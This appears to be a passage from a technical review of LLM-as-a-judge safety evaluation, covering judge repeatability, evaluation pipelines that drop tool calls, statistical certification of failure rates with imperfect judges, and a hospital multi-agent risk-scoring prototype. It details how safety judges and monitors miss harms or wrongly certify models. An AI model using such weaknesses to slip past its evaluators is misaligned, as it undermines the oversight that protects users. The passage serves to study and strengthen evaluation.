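In MagicSchool's early trial, errors were much closer to fully shared. Each of the three judges flagged less than 2% of cases on a single run, and nearly all the flags were false alarms. If errors had been independent between runs, three runs would have removed almost all of these false alarms instead of 40%.

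Even where unanimity works, it suits a review queue better than a safety claim. If 20 of 2,000 answers are harmful, a single run produces about 117 flags, of which only 18 are correct. Requiring three independent runs to agree produces about 15 flags, nearly all correct, so the pharmacists waste little time. But the rule flags only about 0.74% of the answers when 1% are harmful, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be inappropriate for front-line moderation, where a missed harm reaches the user.

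A developer worried about missed harm could instead flag an answer if any run fails it, though this would raise more false alarms. Using different models may also catch harmful answers that one judge passes every time. Google's guidance recommends comparing at least two, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). But different models often seem to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three all got wrong. Hardy and Kim (2026) found that on tasks from school teaching, models behaved more like each other than like experts. They also found that requiring a unanimous vote from several models made the verdicts a worse guide to pupils' learning.

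### What a set of severe failures can show

MagicSchool also tests its judges on 570 synthetic answers with severe faults, such as feedback on an essay that ignores a pupil's disclosure of self-harm. Before the changes, individual judges caught between 73% and 100% of their cases, and afterwards every judge caught 100%.

Each judge has only 12 to 79 cases. Rohlfs and colleagues calculate that the lower 95% confidence limit on the catch rate is 73.5% for a judge with 12 cases and 95.4% for one with 79.

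Those limits apply only to equally blatant faults, because MagicSchool dropped the borderline cases. It also dropped cases on which people and LLM judges disagreed, so if language models tend to overlook some kind of severe fault, the set probably contains no examples of it. The perfect score is therefore partly due to how the company chose the cases, and Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

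The set still works well for detecting bad changes. MagicSchool rejected a proposed student-safety rubric after it passed an answer that ignored a pupil's distress. The pharmacy could likewise add obvious overdoses to the fixed set of answers it regrades, and stop using any new configuration that misses one. Such a set cannot replace pharmacists' labels on the chatbot's own answers.

### Whether the judge receives what it has to assess

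A judge can also give the same wrong verdict repeatedly because software has sent it the wrong text. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined software that converts records of AI agents' work into text for a judge. Agents often act through tool calls, structured commands such as one to change a booking. The software copied the agents' messages but left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps under assessment were blank. The files still matched their hashes (digital fingerprints), because a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash.

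Five configurations of 2026 models assessed each step twice and could answer that they were unable to decide. When the text ended at the step being assessed, Claude Opus 5 gave that answer at least once for every blank step. The other four configurations flagged many blank steps as errors on both runs. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 22 of the 27 blank steps that were correct. Across all 30 correct steps, it flagged 23 on both runs, and a rule requiring two matching verdicts would have accepted all 23 as errors. After the researchers restored the tool calls, it flagged 7 on both runs.

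Two checking programs had approved the files. Different writers had produced them separately, but from the same plan, and both programs accepted a planted tool result that belonged to no call. This is the kind of common error that worries Pothon about pairs of unqualified tools. Xia and colleagues propose four tests for the software around a judge:

1. Send through a record with an action in a structured field, and confirm that the action appears in the judge's text.
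2. Break each written requirement on purpose, and confirm that a checker notices.
3. Make a check fail, and confirm that nothing from the failed run reaches the judge.
4. Change a file after the last check, and confirm that the software refuses to use it.

With three added controls, the software stopped 18 of 19 planted faults before a stand-in for the judge read any file. The other was a leftover script that never ran. The researchers knew the code when they designed the faults, and they chose this software after finding the omission, so the study does not show how common such problems are.

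Lost verdicts can distort a result similarly. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that only about half of one agent's runs on a public leaderboard had triggered grading. The software recorded the rest as failures, which made the agent look worse than it was. In a safety test, the default for missing verdicts could instead favour the developer. If the pharmacy's program records "not harmful" whenever the judge returns no verdict, 40 lost verdicts could hide up to 40 harmful answers. Liu recommends reporting the share of runs that received a grade.

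The judge also needs enough material to recognise a fault. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that giving a judge the source a system's output was based on raised the share of faults it caught by 32 percentage points. A reference on its own did not help. Many of MagicSchool's judges read only the answer, which is enough to spot a text that breaks off mid-sentence but not to check a dose. "Take two tablets" may be right for an adult but dangerous for a small child, so the pharmacy's judge needs the customer's request and the medicine's leaflet as well as the chatbot's answer.

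## A statistical test that certifies a failure rate with an imperfect judge

Once pharmacists have labelled some of the chatbot's answers, the pharmacy can estimate how often its judge errs and correct the measured failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into a test that either certifies that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit or gives no certification. The test accounts for missed failures and false alarms, and the judge's verdicts on the same answer can vary. It works well for a limit such as 25%, but for the pharmacy's limit of 1% it needs an exceptionally good judge, and simpler designs usually do better.

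### From a failure rate to a flag rate

The test starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe. This null hypothesis puts the true failure rate *R* at or above the limit α:

H₀: R ≥ α

The developer certifies the model only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. Certifying an unsafe model is a type I error, and the developer fixes its probability in advance, usually at 5%. Declining to certify a safe model is a type II error, which costs money but does not expose anyone to an unsafe model.

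The developer cannot observe *R* on the judged outputs, only the share that the judge flags. Some flags are failures that the judge has caught, and the rest are false alarms:

flag rate = TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R)

Putting α in place of *R* gives the flag rate to expect from a model exactly at the limit:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

As long as the judge flags unsafe outputs more often than safe ones, the failure rate is below α exactly when the expected flag rate is below α′. Suppose the judge's TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.02. A model that fails exactly 25% of the time would have 24% of its outputs flagged, so α′ is 24% when α is 25%. When α is 1%, α′ is 2.88%. A developer who compared the raw flag rate with the 1% limit would reject even a perfect model, because the judge flags 2% of safe outputs.

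### The critical value

The judge grades a large set of *n* outputs and a smaller calibration set in which people have labelled *m*₁ outputs unsafe and *m*₀ safe. The developer estimates the judge's TPR and FPR by comparing its verdicts on the calibration set with the human labels.

Because α′ now rests on estimates, a flag rate just below it proves little. Feng and colleagues therefore subtract a margin:

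c = α′ − 1.645 × √V

V = α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀

The developer certifies the model if the flag rate is below *c*. The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrong certification. The three terms of *V* account for chance variation in the judged outputs, the estimated TPR and the estimated FPR. The table applies the formula to 10,000 judged outputs and a calibration set of 100 unsafe and 900 safe outputs.

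| | Limit of 25% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Converted threshold α′ | 24.0% | 2.88% |
| Share of *V* from the judged outputs | 21% | 12% |
| Share of *V* from the estimated TPR | 65% | 0.4% |
| Share of *V* from the estimated FPR | 14% | 88% |
| Critical value *c* | 22.5% | 2.07% |
| True failure rate that passes half the time | 23.3% | 0.08% |

With a limit of 25%, a model only has to be about two points better than the limit to have an even chance of passing. With a limit of 1%, a model that never fails passes only 56% of the time, because its expected flag rate of 2% is barely below the critical value. Grading an unlimited number of outputs would raise that pass rate only to 60%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 900 safe calibration items. The developer would need about 1,940 of these items for such a model to pass 80% of the time.

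### How firm the 5% is

Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of wrong certification is at most 5% plus terms that shrink as the three samples grow, but their proof does not establish how large those terms are. This result is weaker than the 5% guarantee for finite samples that they describe.

The risk of wrong certification can be very large when the calibration set has few unsafe items. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures, never raises a false alarm, and has only ten unsafe items in its calibration set. It has a 35% chance of catching all ten. If it does, its estimated TPR is 1, so the TPR term in *V* is zero and the margin nearly disappears. With 10,000 judged outputs, the test would then almost certainly certify a model that fails exactly 25% of the time. The real risk of wrongly certifying that model is therefore about 35%.

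Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or the calibration set is extremely small (fewer than five items, for example). Ten unsafe items are evidently too few as well. The researchers suggest exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limits as a remedy, and a safety case should probably use these from the start.

One of their examples shows how a small calibration set can mislead. A language model sorted tweets into hate speech and other speech, and was wrong 41% of the time, above the 30% limit. In the calibration set of 25 tweets, the judge wrongly objected to 9 of the 17 that the model had classified correctly, which put the estimated false positive rate at 53% and the converted threshold at 67%. In the large set, the judge objected to about 45% of the classifications, which was below the threshold, so the test wrongly certified the model.

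### The experiments

In simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judged outputs and a 25% limit on the failure rate, the test kept wrong certifications within 5%, even when Feng and colleagues held the judge's TPR at 0.95 and made its FPR much worse. However, the test passed safe models less often as the FPR rose. At an FPR of 0.05, it passed them far more often than a test based on the 100 human labels alone, but at 0.50 it did no better than that test and sometimes did worse.

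The experiments on real data gave similar results. They covered two small models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and a third model's answers in SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels. The judges were open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, much weaker than the best judges of late 2026. The approach benefited most from accurate judges.

Feng and colleagues also compared two single prompts with a combination that flagged a comment only when both prompts flagged it. They report that the combination had a higher TPR and a lower FPR. Requiring agreement cannot raise the TPR, so something else in the set-up probably differed.

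### When human labels alone do better

A judge is worth using only if it beats the obvious alternative, which is to estimate the failure rate from the human labels and ignore the judge. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for this. With many judged outputs and a calibration set drawn at random, the judge-based test passes safe models more often if and only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

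For the judge in the example, the left side is 0.77. With a limit of 25% and a true failure rate of 20%, the right side is 0.26, so the judge helps a good deal. With a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the right side is 4.2. The left side cannot exceed 1, so raising the TPR would not be enough. The FPR would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2%, or one false alarm in roughly 450 safe answers.

Judges can fall short on common outcomes too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They used the same correction in the form of an estimate:

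estimated failure rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. It removed most of the bias in the raw scores, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and none of the seven judges gave a more precise result than the same number of human labels would have. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to doing so, and on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to do so. Whether a judge saves labour therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

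Much of the difficulty comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates. If the developer knew that the TPR was exactly 0.90 and the FPR exactly 0.02, the last two terms of *V* would vanish. The critical value for the 1% limit would rise from 2.07% to 2.60%, and a perfect model would pass almost every time instead of 56% of the time. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

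They suggest narrowing it with prior knowledge, for example that the judge's true positive rate is at least 0.8. But if the judge is worse than the assumed minimum, the test can certify unsafe models too often.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, take the limits on the judge's TPR and FPR from the calibration data. Their method estimates both rates together with the failure rate, keeping TPR and FPR within 75% credible intervals. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. But a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, and the estimate can then be biased. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants the smallest average error, but a safety case has to limit the risk of certifying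 an unsafe model.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects for the judge's errors without estimating its TPR or FPR. The developer takes the judge's flag rate on the large set and adds the average difference on the labelled set, calculated as human label minus judge verdict. If the judge flags 6% of the large set and 7% of the labelled set, and people find failures in 5% of the labelled set, the difference is −2 percentage points and the estimated failure rate is 4%.

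A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human failure rate + λ × (flag rate on the large set − flag rate on the labelled set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. They also proved that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no verdicts. Their formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points, for the judge in the example with 1,000 randomly chosen human labels and 10,000 judged outputs:

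| Method | True failure rate 25% | True failure rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| PPI | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| PPI++ | 0.72 | 0.27 |

At 25%, all three methods improve on the human labels alone. At 1%, error-rate correction and ordinary PPI make the estimate worse, because the false alarms add more noise than the extra outputs remove. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.28, but it gains little over the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues also found in their experiments that PPI methods usually passed more safe models than their own test did.

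Error-rate correction has an advantage when failures are rare. PPI assumes that the labelled set contains the same share of failures as the large set, whereas Lee and colleagues show that error-rate correction needs only the TPR and FPR to stay the same. In the worked example, 10% of the calibration items are unsafe because a developer has to collect extra failures to estimate the TPR. If PPI used that set without reweighting, it would estimate a true failure rate of 1% as 2.1%. Overestimating is the safer error, but a labelled set with a smaller share of failures than real use would make the estimate too low.

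Separate error rates also make it easier for a reviewer to question the judge's accuracy. If a safety case relies on the claim that "the judge catches 90% of harmful answers", the reviewer can ask which harmful answers, a question that is easier to overlook with a single PPI correction. PPI++ is still the better choice if the developer can label a random sample of the current system's outputs.

### Why the judge need not be repeatable

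None of these formulas contains a term for repeatability. Feng and colleagues treat the true label of an output as fixed but let the judge's verdict be random. One judge might catch the same 90% of failures on every run, while another has a 90% chance of catching each failure on any run. If each grades a random sample once, their flag counts have the same distribution, and the test treats them alike.

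The test requires the judge to have the same error rates on both sets, so its configuration has to stay fixed. If the developer grades each answer three times and takes the majority, that rule is part of the configuration, and the calibration set has to be graded the same way. The three verdicts still count as one output. Gautam and colleagues similarly say that changing the scenarios, rubric, judge or sampling settings of their scoring tool creates a new instrument, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

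The correction also changes how to read the large swings that Zhang found between wordings. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5%, and two prompts have these error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Raw flag rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient wording | 0.90 | 0.02 | 6.4% | (6.4 − 2) / 0.88 = 5% |
| Strict wording | 0.98 | 0.10 | 14.4% | (14.4 − 10) / 0.88 = 5% |

The raw rates differ by a factor of more than two, yet both imply the same true rate. Zhang's 13.3% and 37.5% might also imply a single true rate, but nobody can tell without human labels. With the calibration set from the example, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.6 points for the lenient wording and 1.2 for the strict one, because the strict wording produces more false alarms, which add uncertainty.

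It would be dangerous to calibrate the judge with the strict wording and then grade the large set with the lenient one. The critical value for a 5% limit would be 12.7%, and a model that failed 12% of the time would pass about half the time. An unannounced update to the judge between calibration and testing could cause the same error.

The developer also has to choose the judge's wording before the final calibration. Feng and colleagues recommend selecting the judge on a separate set of labelled items, because picking the wording that looks best on the calibration set makes a wrong certification more likely. Without a separate set, the developer can divide the 5% risk by the number of wordings tried. Ten wordings would get 0.5% each, which would raise the multiplier in the critical value from 1.645 to 2.576.

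### Two simpler designs for a 1% limit

Reviewers could check a random sample of outputs themselves, without the judge. By the same reasoning as in the 29-of-29 crack demonstration, 299 outputs without a failure are enough to certify the model, because a model that fails 1% of the time would pass that check with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. A perfect model always passes. To allow for one failure, reviewers need 473 outputs in total. They have to decide this before they start, because extending the sample only after a failure would give the model a second chance to pass.

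A two-stage design uses the judge as a filter. The judge grades every output, and people check every flag. False alarms no longer count against the model, so the FPR affects only the workload. A model that fails 1% of the time produces a confirmed failure in 0.9% of outputs if the TPR is 0.90. The developer therefore needs *n* outputs with no confirmed failure, where

(1 − 0.01 × 0.90)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such *n* is 332. With an FPR of 2%, people would have to read about seven flagged outputs from a perfect model, compared with 299 outputs in the human-only design.

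The saving depends on the TPR. If the TPR is actually 0.50, a model at the 1% limit passes 19% of the time, and the 332 outputs show only that the failure rate is below 1.8%. The developer would need 598 outputs to support the original claim.

| True failure rate | Judge-based test | 299 outputs checked by people | Two-stage, TPR 0.90 | Two-stage, TPR really 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
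| 0.1% | 49% | 74% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 19% |

The table gives the chance of passing. Good models have the highest chance in the last column, but only because the judge misses half of their failures.

A measured TPR of 0.90 is uncertain. If the judge catches 90 of 100 unsafe calibration items, the true TPR could be as low as 0.82. To keep the total risk at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for an overestimated TPR and 2.5% for luck in the main sample. The developer then needs about 446 outputs instead of 332, which adds only two or three false alarms for people to read.

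Because judged outputs cost little, the developer can also grade many more than the minimum and so rely less on the TPR. The pharmacy already has 2,000 judged answers with 8 flags. If pharmacists checked the 8 and found them all harmless, the claim of "fewer than 1%" would hold as long as the judge catches at least 15% of harmful answers. If they found all 8 harmful, the judge would have to catch at least 72%. A reviewer may readily accept that the judge catches at least 15%, even without a precise estimate of the TPR.

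### Testing the assumptions

The formulas hold when each output is drawn independently and the judge's errors on different outputs are unrelated. If the developer takes ten answers from each conversation, and errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the true variance is 2.8 times what the formula gives. The risk of wrong certification then rises from 5% to about 16%.

Hierarchical Bayesian models can account for such groups. UK AISI's *HiBayES* fits a separate level of variation for repeated runs, questions and subject areas, and reports the uncertainty at each level. It is meant partly for small datasets, since a single attempt at a complex agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. UK AISI demonstrated it on benchmark scores. To use it with an LLM judge, a developer would still need human labels and would have to add the judge's TPR and FPR to the model.

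The judge's error rates must be the same on the calibration set and the judged outputs, and even a small mismatch matters a lot when the limit is low. Suppose the safe calibration items are slightly trickier than ordinary ones, and the judge's FPR is 3% on them but 2% on the judged outputs. With a 1% limit, the converted threshold is then about one point too high, and the risk of certifying a model at the limit rises from 5% to about 50%. Such items make an unsafe model more likely to pass this test, though developers like to collect them for calibration because they reveal a judge's weaknesses.

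*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that error rates vary with the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that ignoring this can make a corrected comparison between models less accurate than an uncorrected one. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one judge, Mistral Large, the gap between TPR and FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected scores put it about 13 points behind. Correcting them with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind.

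Separate calibration for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the gap between TPR and FPR for each model, with an interval, and weakening the claim if the gap is small or differs between models. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in this gap between models included zero, but the shared correction still produced a clear winner between two nearly equal models, so an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing a correction. A new version of the pharmacy's chatbot should count as a new model and get its own calibration set.

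An implausibly low flag rate is another warning. A judge with an FPR of 2% should flag about 40 of 2,000 answers even if all of them are safe. If the pharmacy had estimated the judge's FPR at 2%, its 8 flags would pass the test easily, but so few flags would be almost impossible if that estimate applied to those answers. The corrected failure rate would also be negative, at −1.8%. The pharmacy should then look for a mismatch between the two sets rather than accept the certificate.

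The test assumes that the human labels are correct. Suppose 9 of the 900 calibration answers that pharmacists labelled safe are actually harmful. The judge correctly flags most of these, but the pharmacy counts the flags as false alarms, and the estimated false positive rate rises from 2% to about 2.9%. A chatbot with a failure rate at the 1% limit would then pass about 44% of the time. Feng and colleagues note that people often disagree about safety, and they leave disputed labels for future work. Two pharmacists could label each answer independently and settle their disagreements, though this would not remove errors that both make.

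If 1% of the chatbot's answers are harmful, pharmacists would have to read about 10,000 random answers to find 100 harmful ones, and by then they would know the failure rate without a judge. In practice, the 100 unsafe items have to come from other sources, such as an earlier and worse version of the chatbot, customers' complaints, deliberate attacks or answers that pharmacists write themselves. Error-rate correction allows these extra failures only if the judge catches them as often as it catches the chatbot's real ones, which is doubtful for invented overdoses. The pharmacy could estimate the TPR separately for each source and kind of harm, and use the lowest figure in the two-stage calculation. Having 2,000 judged answers and no confirmed failure leaves room for such a pessimistic estimate.

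## Hospital risk assessment: a safety argument built around a language-model judge

The correction for a judge's errors works on yes-or-no verdicts that people can label right or wrong. Some judges instead combine several opinions into one score, and it is less clear what a safety case can conclude from a score such as 85 out of 100. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) examine one such score, from a prototype that uses several agents to assess patients before surgery. They conclude that judges need more deterministic calculation before a safety argument can rely on them. That would help, but it would not fix the most dangerous failure in their example, where every agent overlooks the same fact.

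Clegg and colleagues report no error statistics, on the grounds that these depend on the model. The paper therefore shows how a developer might argue from such a score and where the argument is weak, but not how often the system is wrong. They planned to submit the paper early in 2026, but the university's repository still listed it as a preprint that May, and no revised version seems to have appeared since.

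### The bleomycin hazard

Before an operation under general anaesthetic, staff at a pre-operative clinic read the patient's record and list the risks. Kotzé, Lawton and Howell (2025) report in *Development, external validation and integration into clinical workflow of machine learning models* that the NHS England standard contract now requires this kind of assessment for patients awaiting surgery, but that most of the work is still manual.

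One risk that staff can miss is past treatment with bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that may leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen indefinitely. Anaesthetists routinely give patients much more oxygen than room air contains, which can scar the lungs of someone who has had bleomycin, even years later. Mortality in the reported cases is high. Hospitals used to put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes, but in an electronic record the warning may be one flag among many.

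The anaesthetist's assessment on the morning of surgery is usually the main check. Clegg and colleagues imagine an anaesthetist who starts from the system's assessment and, because several agents have compared their findings, assumes that it contains no critical omissions. A falsely reassuring score could then weaken the main check. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues more generally that a judge in a clinical workflow is no longer only a measuring tool, and suggests that such judges may need trials in the setting where staff will use them.

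### How the prototype scores agreement

Each agent is a language model with instructions for a particular role. They work in sequence:

1. A surgeon agent suggests a suitable operation.
2. An anaesthetist agent reads the patient's record, writes a brief on the risks and chooses which specialists to consult.
3. Each specialist agent, such as a cardiologist or a kidney specialist, writes its own brief and copies supporting extracts word for word from the record.
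4. An adjudicator compares the anaesthetist's brief with each specialist's and scores their agreement from 0 to 100.

The adjudicator is the LLM judge. Its listed inputs are the two briefs, the extracts behind them and the specialist's "quality gates" (safety rules for each specialty), but not the patient's record. One kidney rule is to delay the operation and correct the patient's potassium if it is 6.0 or higher.

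Clegg and colleagues call the scenario imaginary, and it does not match how hospitals work. They based the risk categories on a small set of patient records from a public dataset. A real version would count as a medical device and need a full safety audit.

The score combines five measures, each between 0 and 1:

| Measure | Weight | What the adjudicator assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | Share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist's brief also lists |
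| Critical items | 30% | Whether the anaesthetist's brief deals with every quality gate that the evidence triggers |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | Whether its statements are accurate and precise |
| Prioritisation | 10% | Whether it ranks the main risks in a similar order |
| Actionability | 10% | Whether it recommends similar monitoring, preparation and reasons for delay |

One major missed gate caps the critical-items measure at 0.4, and several cap it at 0.2. A major miss also caps the overall score at 69 and sends the case to a person. Scores of 90 or more count as high agreement, 70 to 89 as medium, 40 to 69 as low, and below 40 as very low.

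Suppose the anaesthetist's brief contains eight of a specialist's ten risks and misses one major gate, but is otherwise perfect. The weighted score is

100 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 76

The cap cuts this to 69, so the grade falls from medium to low and a person reviews the case. The table compares this result with three others.

| Case | Coverage | Critical items | Other three measures | Weighted score | Final score |
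|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risks missing, one of them a major gate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 76 | 69, with review |
| Critical items scored at zero, all else perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 69, with review |
| Specialist finds the bleomycin, anaesthetist misses it, no gate covers it | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 97 | 97 |
| Both agents miss the bleomycin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Clegg and colleagues warn that a high score on one measure can hide a low score on a more important one. Without the overall cap, their own weights would allow this, because a brief could score zero for critical items and still get a medium grade.

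The cap works only for hazards that have a gate. If the respiratory specialist lists bleomycin among ten risks but has no gate for it, the anaesthetist loses three points for coverage by omitting it. The adjudicator would probably also deduct points for priorities and recommended actions, but even zero for both would leave a score of 77, a medium grade. A hospital could add a gate for every known hazard, but the York team had to shorten the agents' instructions because long ones confused them. Keeping the list of gates short also made the specialists' briefs much more consistent.

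If neither agent mentions the bleomycin, the adjudicator has nothing to compare. The anaesthetist's brief contains every risk on the specialist's list and no extract triggers a gate, so the dashboard shows the patient in green. The anaesthetist agent also decides which specialists to consult, so if it overlooks the chemotherapy, it has less reason to call the specialist most likely to notice it.

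### What the York team doubts about the score

The adjudicator may not calculate coverage the way it describes. When Clegg and colleagues asked for its method, it replied that it divided the number of matched items by the specialist's total. But the prompt, which a model had drafted, contained only a request for the percentage of "salient risks" that the anaesthetist's brief captured, with no formula or definition of "salient". Even with an explicit formula, the adjudicator might predict a plausible number instead of calculating one.

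The paper's description of coverage does not match its example. Clegg and colleagues call coverage a Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of distinct items across both lists. If the specialist lists 10 risks, the anaesthetist lists 12 and 8 match, the Jaccard index is 8/14, or 0.57. Their example instead divides 8 by the specialist's 10 to get 0.8. The choice of formula changes the final score by about seven points.

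Matching items is also uncertain. In one run, the anaesthetist agent rewrote "arterial oxygen saturation" as "SpO₂", and nobody could guarantee that the adjudicator would recognise every such variant. Developers can make the agents use a fixed vocabulary, but they cannot impose one on existing patient records. The same problem arises with bleomycin, because a record may name only a drug combination that includes it, such as ABVD or BEP.

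Some measures have no defined quantity. For correctness, the adjudicator must judge whether the anaesthetist's statements are "factually supported" and "penalise" inaccuracies, but the prompt does not specify how much to deduct or whether a dangerous error should lower the score more than a trivial one. Harmless wording can lower the specificity score. For example, the score falls if the brief mentions "low oxygen" without the reading of 88%, although an anaesthetist would understand the risk. Such deductions could send cases for review unnecessarily.

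The adjudicator writes a note explaining each score, but Clegg and colleagues do not accept the note as evidence of how it produced the score. A model can write a convincing explanation even if it produced the score in some other way. The extracts are better evidence because a person can check them against the record, though reviewers had trouble matching them to the briefs.

Clegg and colleagues therefore recommend that developers define each measure's quantities explicitly, use ordinary program code for the calculation and keep extracts that a reviewer can trace. They also recommend that developers send critical judgments to a person when agreement is low, and justify the weights. They acknowledge that recognising synonyms and deciding whether a statement has factual support will still depend on the model, and they question the value of such soft measures even when a judge applies them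 consistently.

Some researchers still use methods they criticise. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the claims in medical answers into correct and incorrect ones, then calculated the recall itself. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to make the results deterministic, but the model could still have done the division incorrectly.

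### Does exact arithmetic help when the inputs are judgments?

Two studies of heart patients suggest that ordinary code helps a lot if the formula is complicated and the model extracts the facts correctly. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 30 invented patient notes and asked them to extract the facts, estimate ten-year risk with the SCORE2 formula and assign each patient to one of three risk categories.

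The models extracted the formula's inputs almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99. But on the 20 patients to whom the formula applied, their chance-corrected agreement with cardiologists on the risk category was only 0.15 to 0.61. When the researchers applied the formula to the extracted facts themselves, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. The models often chose categories that contradicted their own risk estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its estimate in 15 of 40 cases.

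That comparison probably makes ordinary code look better than it should, because the models had to recall the formula from training instead of reading it in the prompt. The notes were also only 100 to 200 words long, whereas a mention of bleomycin may be deep in years of records. Even in these short notes, the models were much worse at identifying additional risk factors that needed interpretation, with an F1 score of 0.32 for a family history of early heart disease.

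The York score is much simpler than SCORE2. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the records of 255 patients at a German heart centre. For a score that only adds up points, the models' totals matched their own components more than 97% of the time. For EuroSCORE II, which uses a logistic formula, five of the six models produced matching totals in at most 15.8% of cases. The York score is a weighted sum of five numbers, which is closer to adding up points, so a current model would probably calculate it correctly most of the time.

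Roeschl and colleagues also compared two systems that used the same code for the final calculation. In the first, the models looked up passages from the medical literature to help them extract each fact, while in the second they followed detailed instructions from experts. Average agreement with the cardiologists was 0.39 for the first system and 0.78 for the second. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to extraction, since the arithmetic was the same.

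By contrast, *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* found a lower average error when language models calculated EuroSCORE II than when an algorithm did, though it raised concerns about reproducibility. One possible reason for the lower error is that a formula passes on any mistake in its inputs.

Using code to calculate the total at least guarantees that it follows from the scores on the separate criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, introduced a measure called schematic adherence, the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its criterion scores can explain. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports a range from 0.10 for one judge to 0.74 for another. If code adds up the York score and applies the caps, schematic adherence is 1 by construction, and a reviewer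 can trace a score of 69 to a particular missed gate.

This does not make the total more accurate. *CriterAlign* (2026) compared ways of predicting which of two pieces of code people would prefer. When a judge scored each piece separately against a list of criteria, a fixed sum of the scores was right 47.5% of the time, and a second model that weighed the scores was right 50.3% of the time. A single judge that gave one overall verdict was right 60.4% of the time. The best system compared the two pieces directly on each criterion and reached 66.3%. How the judge assessed the criteria mattered more than how the results were combined.

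In the York prototype, any instability in the gate verdicts would also affect the score, even though the code calculates it exactly. With coverage of 0.8 and everything else perfect, the score is 94. If the adjudicator changes one yes-or-no judgment on the next run and decides that the brief has missed a major gate, the score drops to 69, from a high grade to a low one.

A safety case should therefore focus mainly on those judgments. Some gates do not need a language model. If the laboratory system stores potassium as a number, a program can compare it with 6.0 directly. For the others, clinicians can label a set of briefs and measure how often the adjudicator recognises a missed gate. They should measure this separately for different kinds of patient, since *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) warns that a judge can score consistently and still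 be biased against some groups or misjudge severity.

### Omissions that agreement cannot reveal

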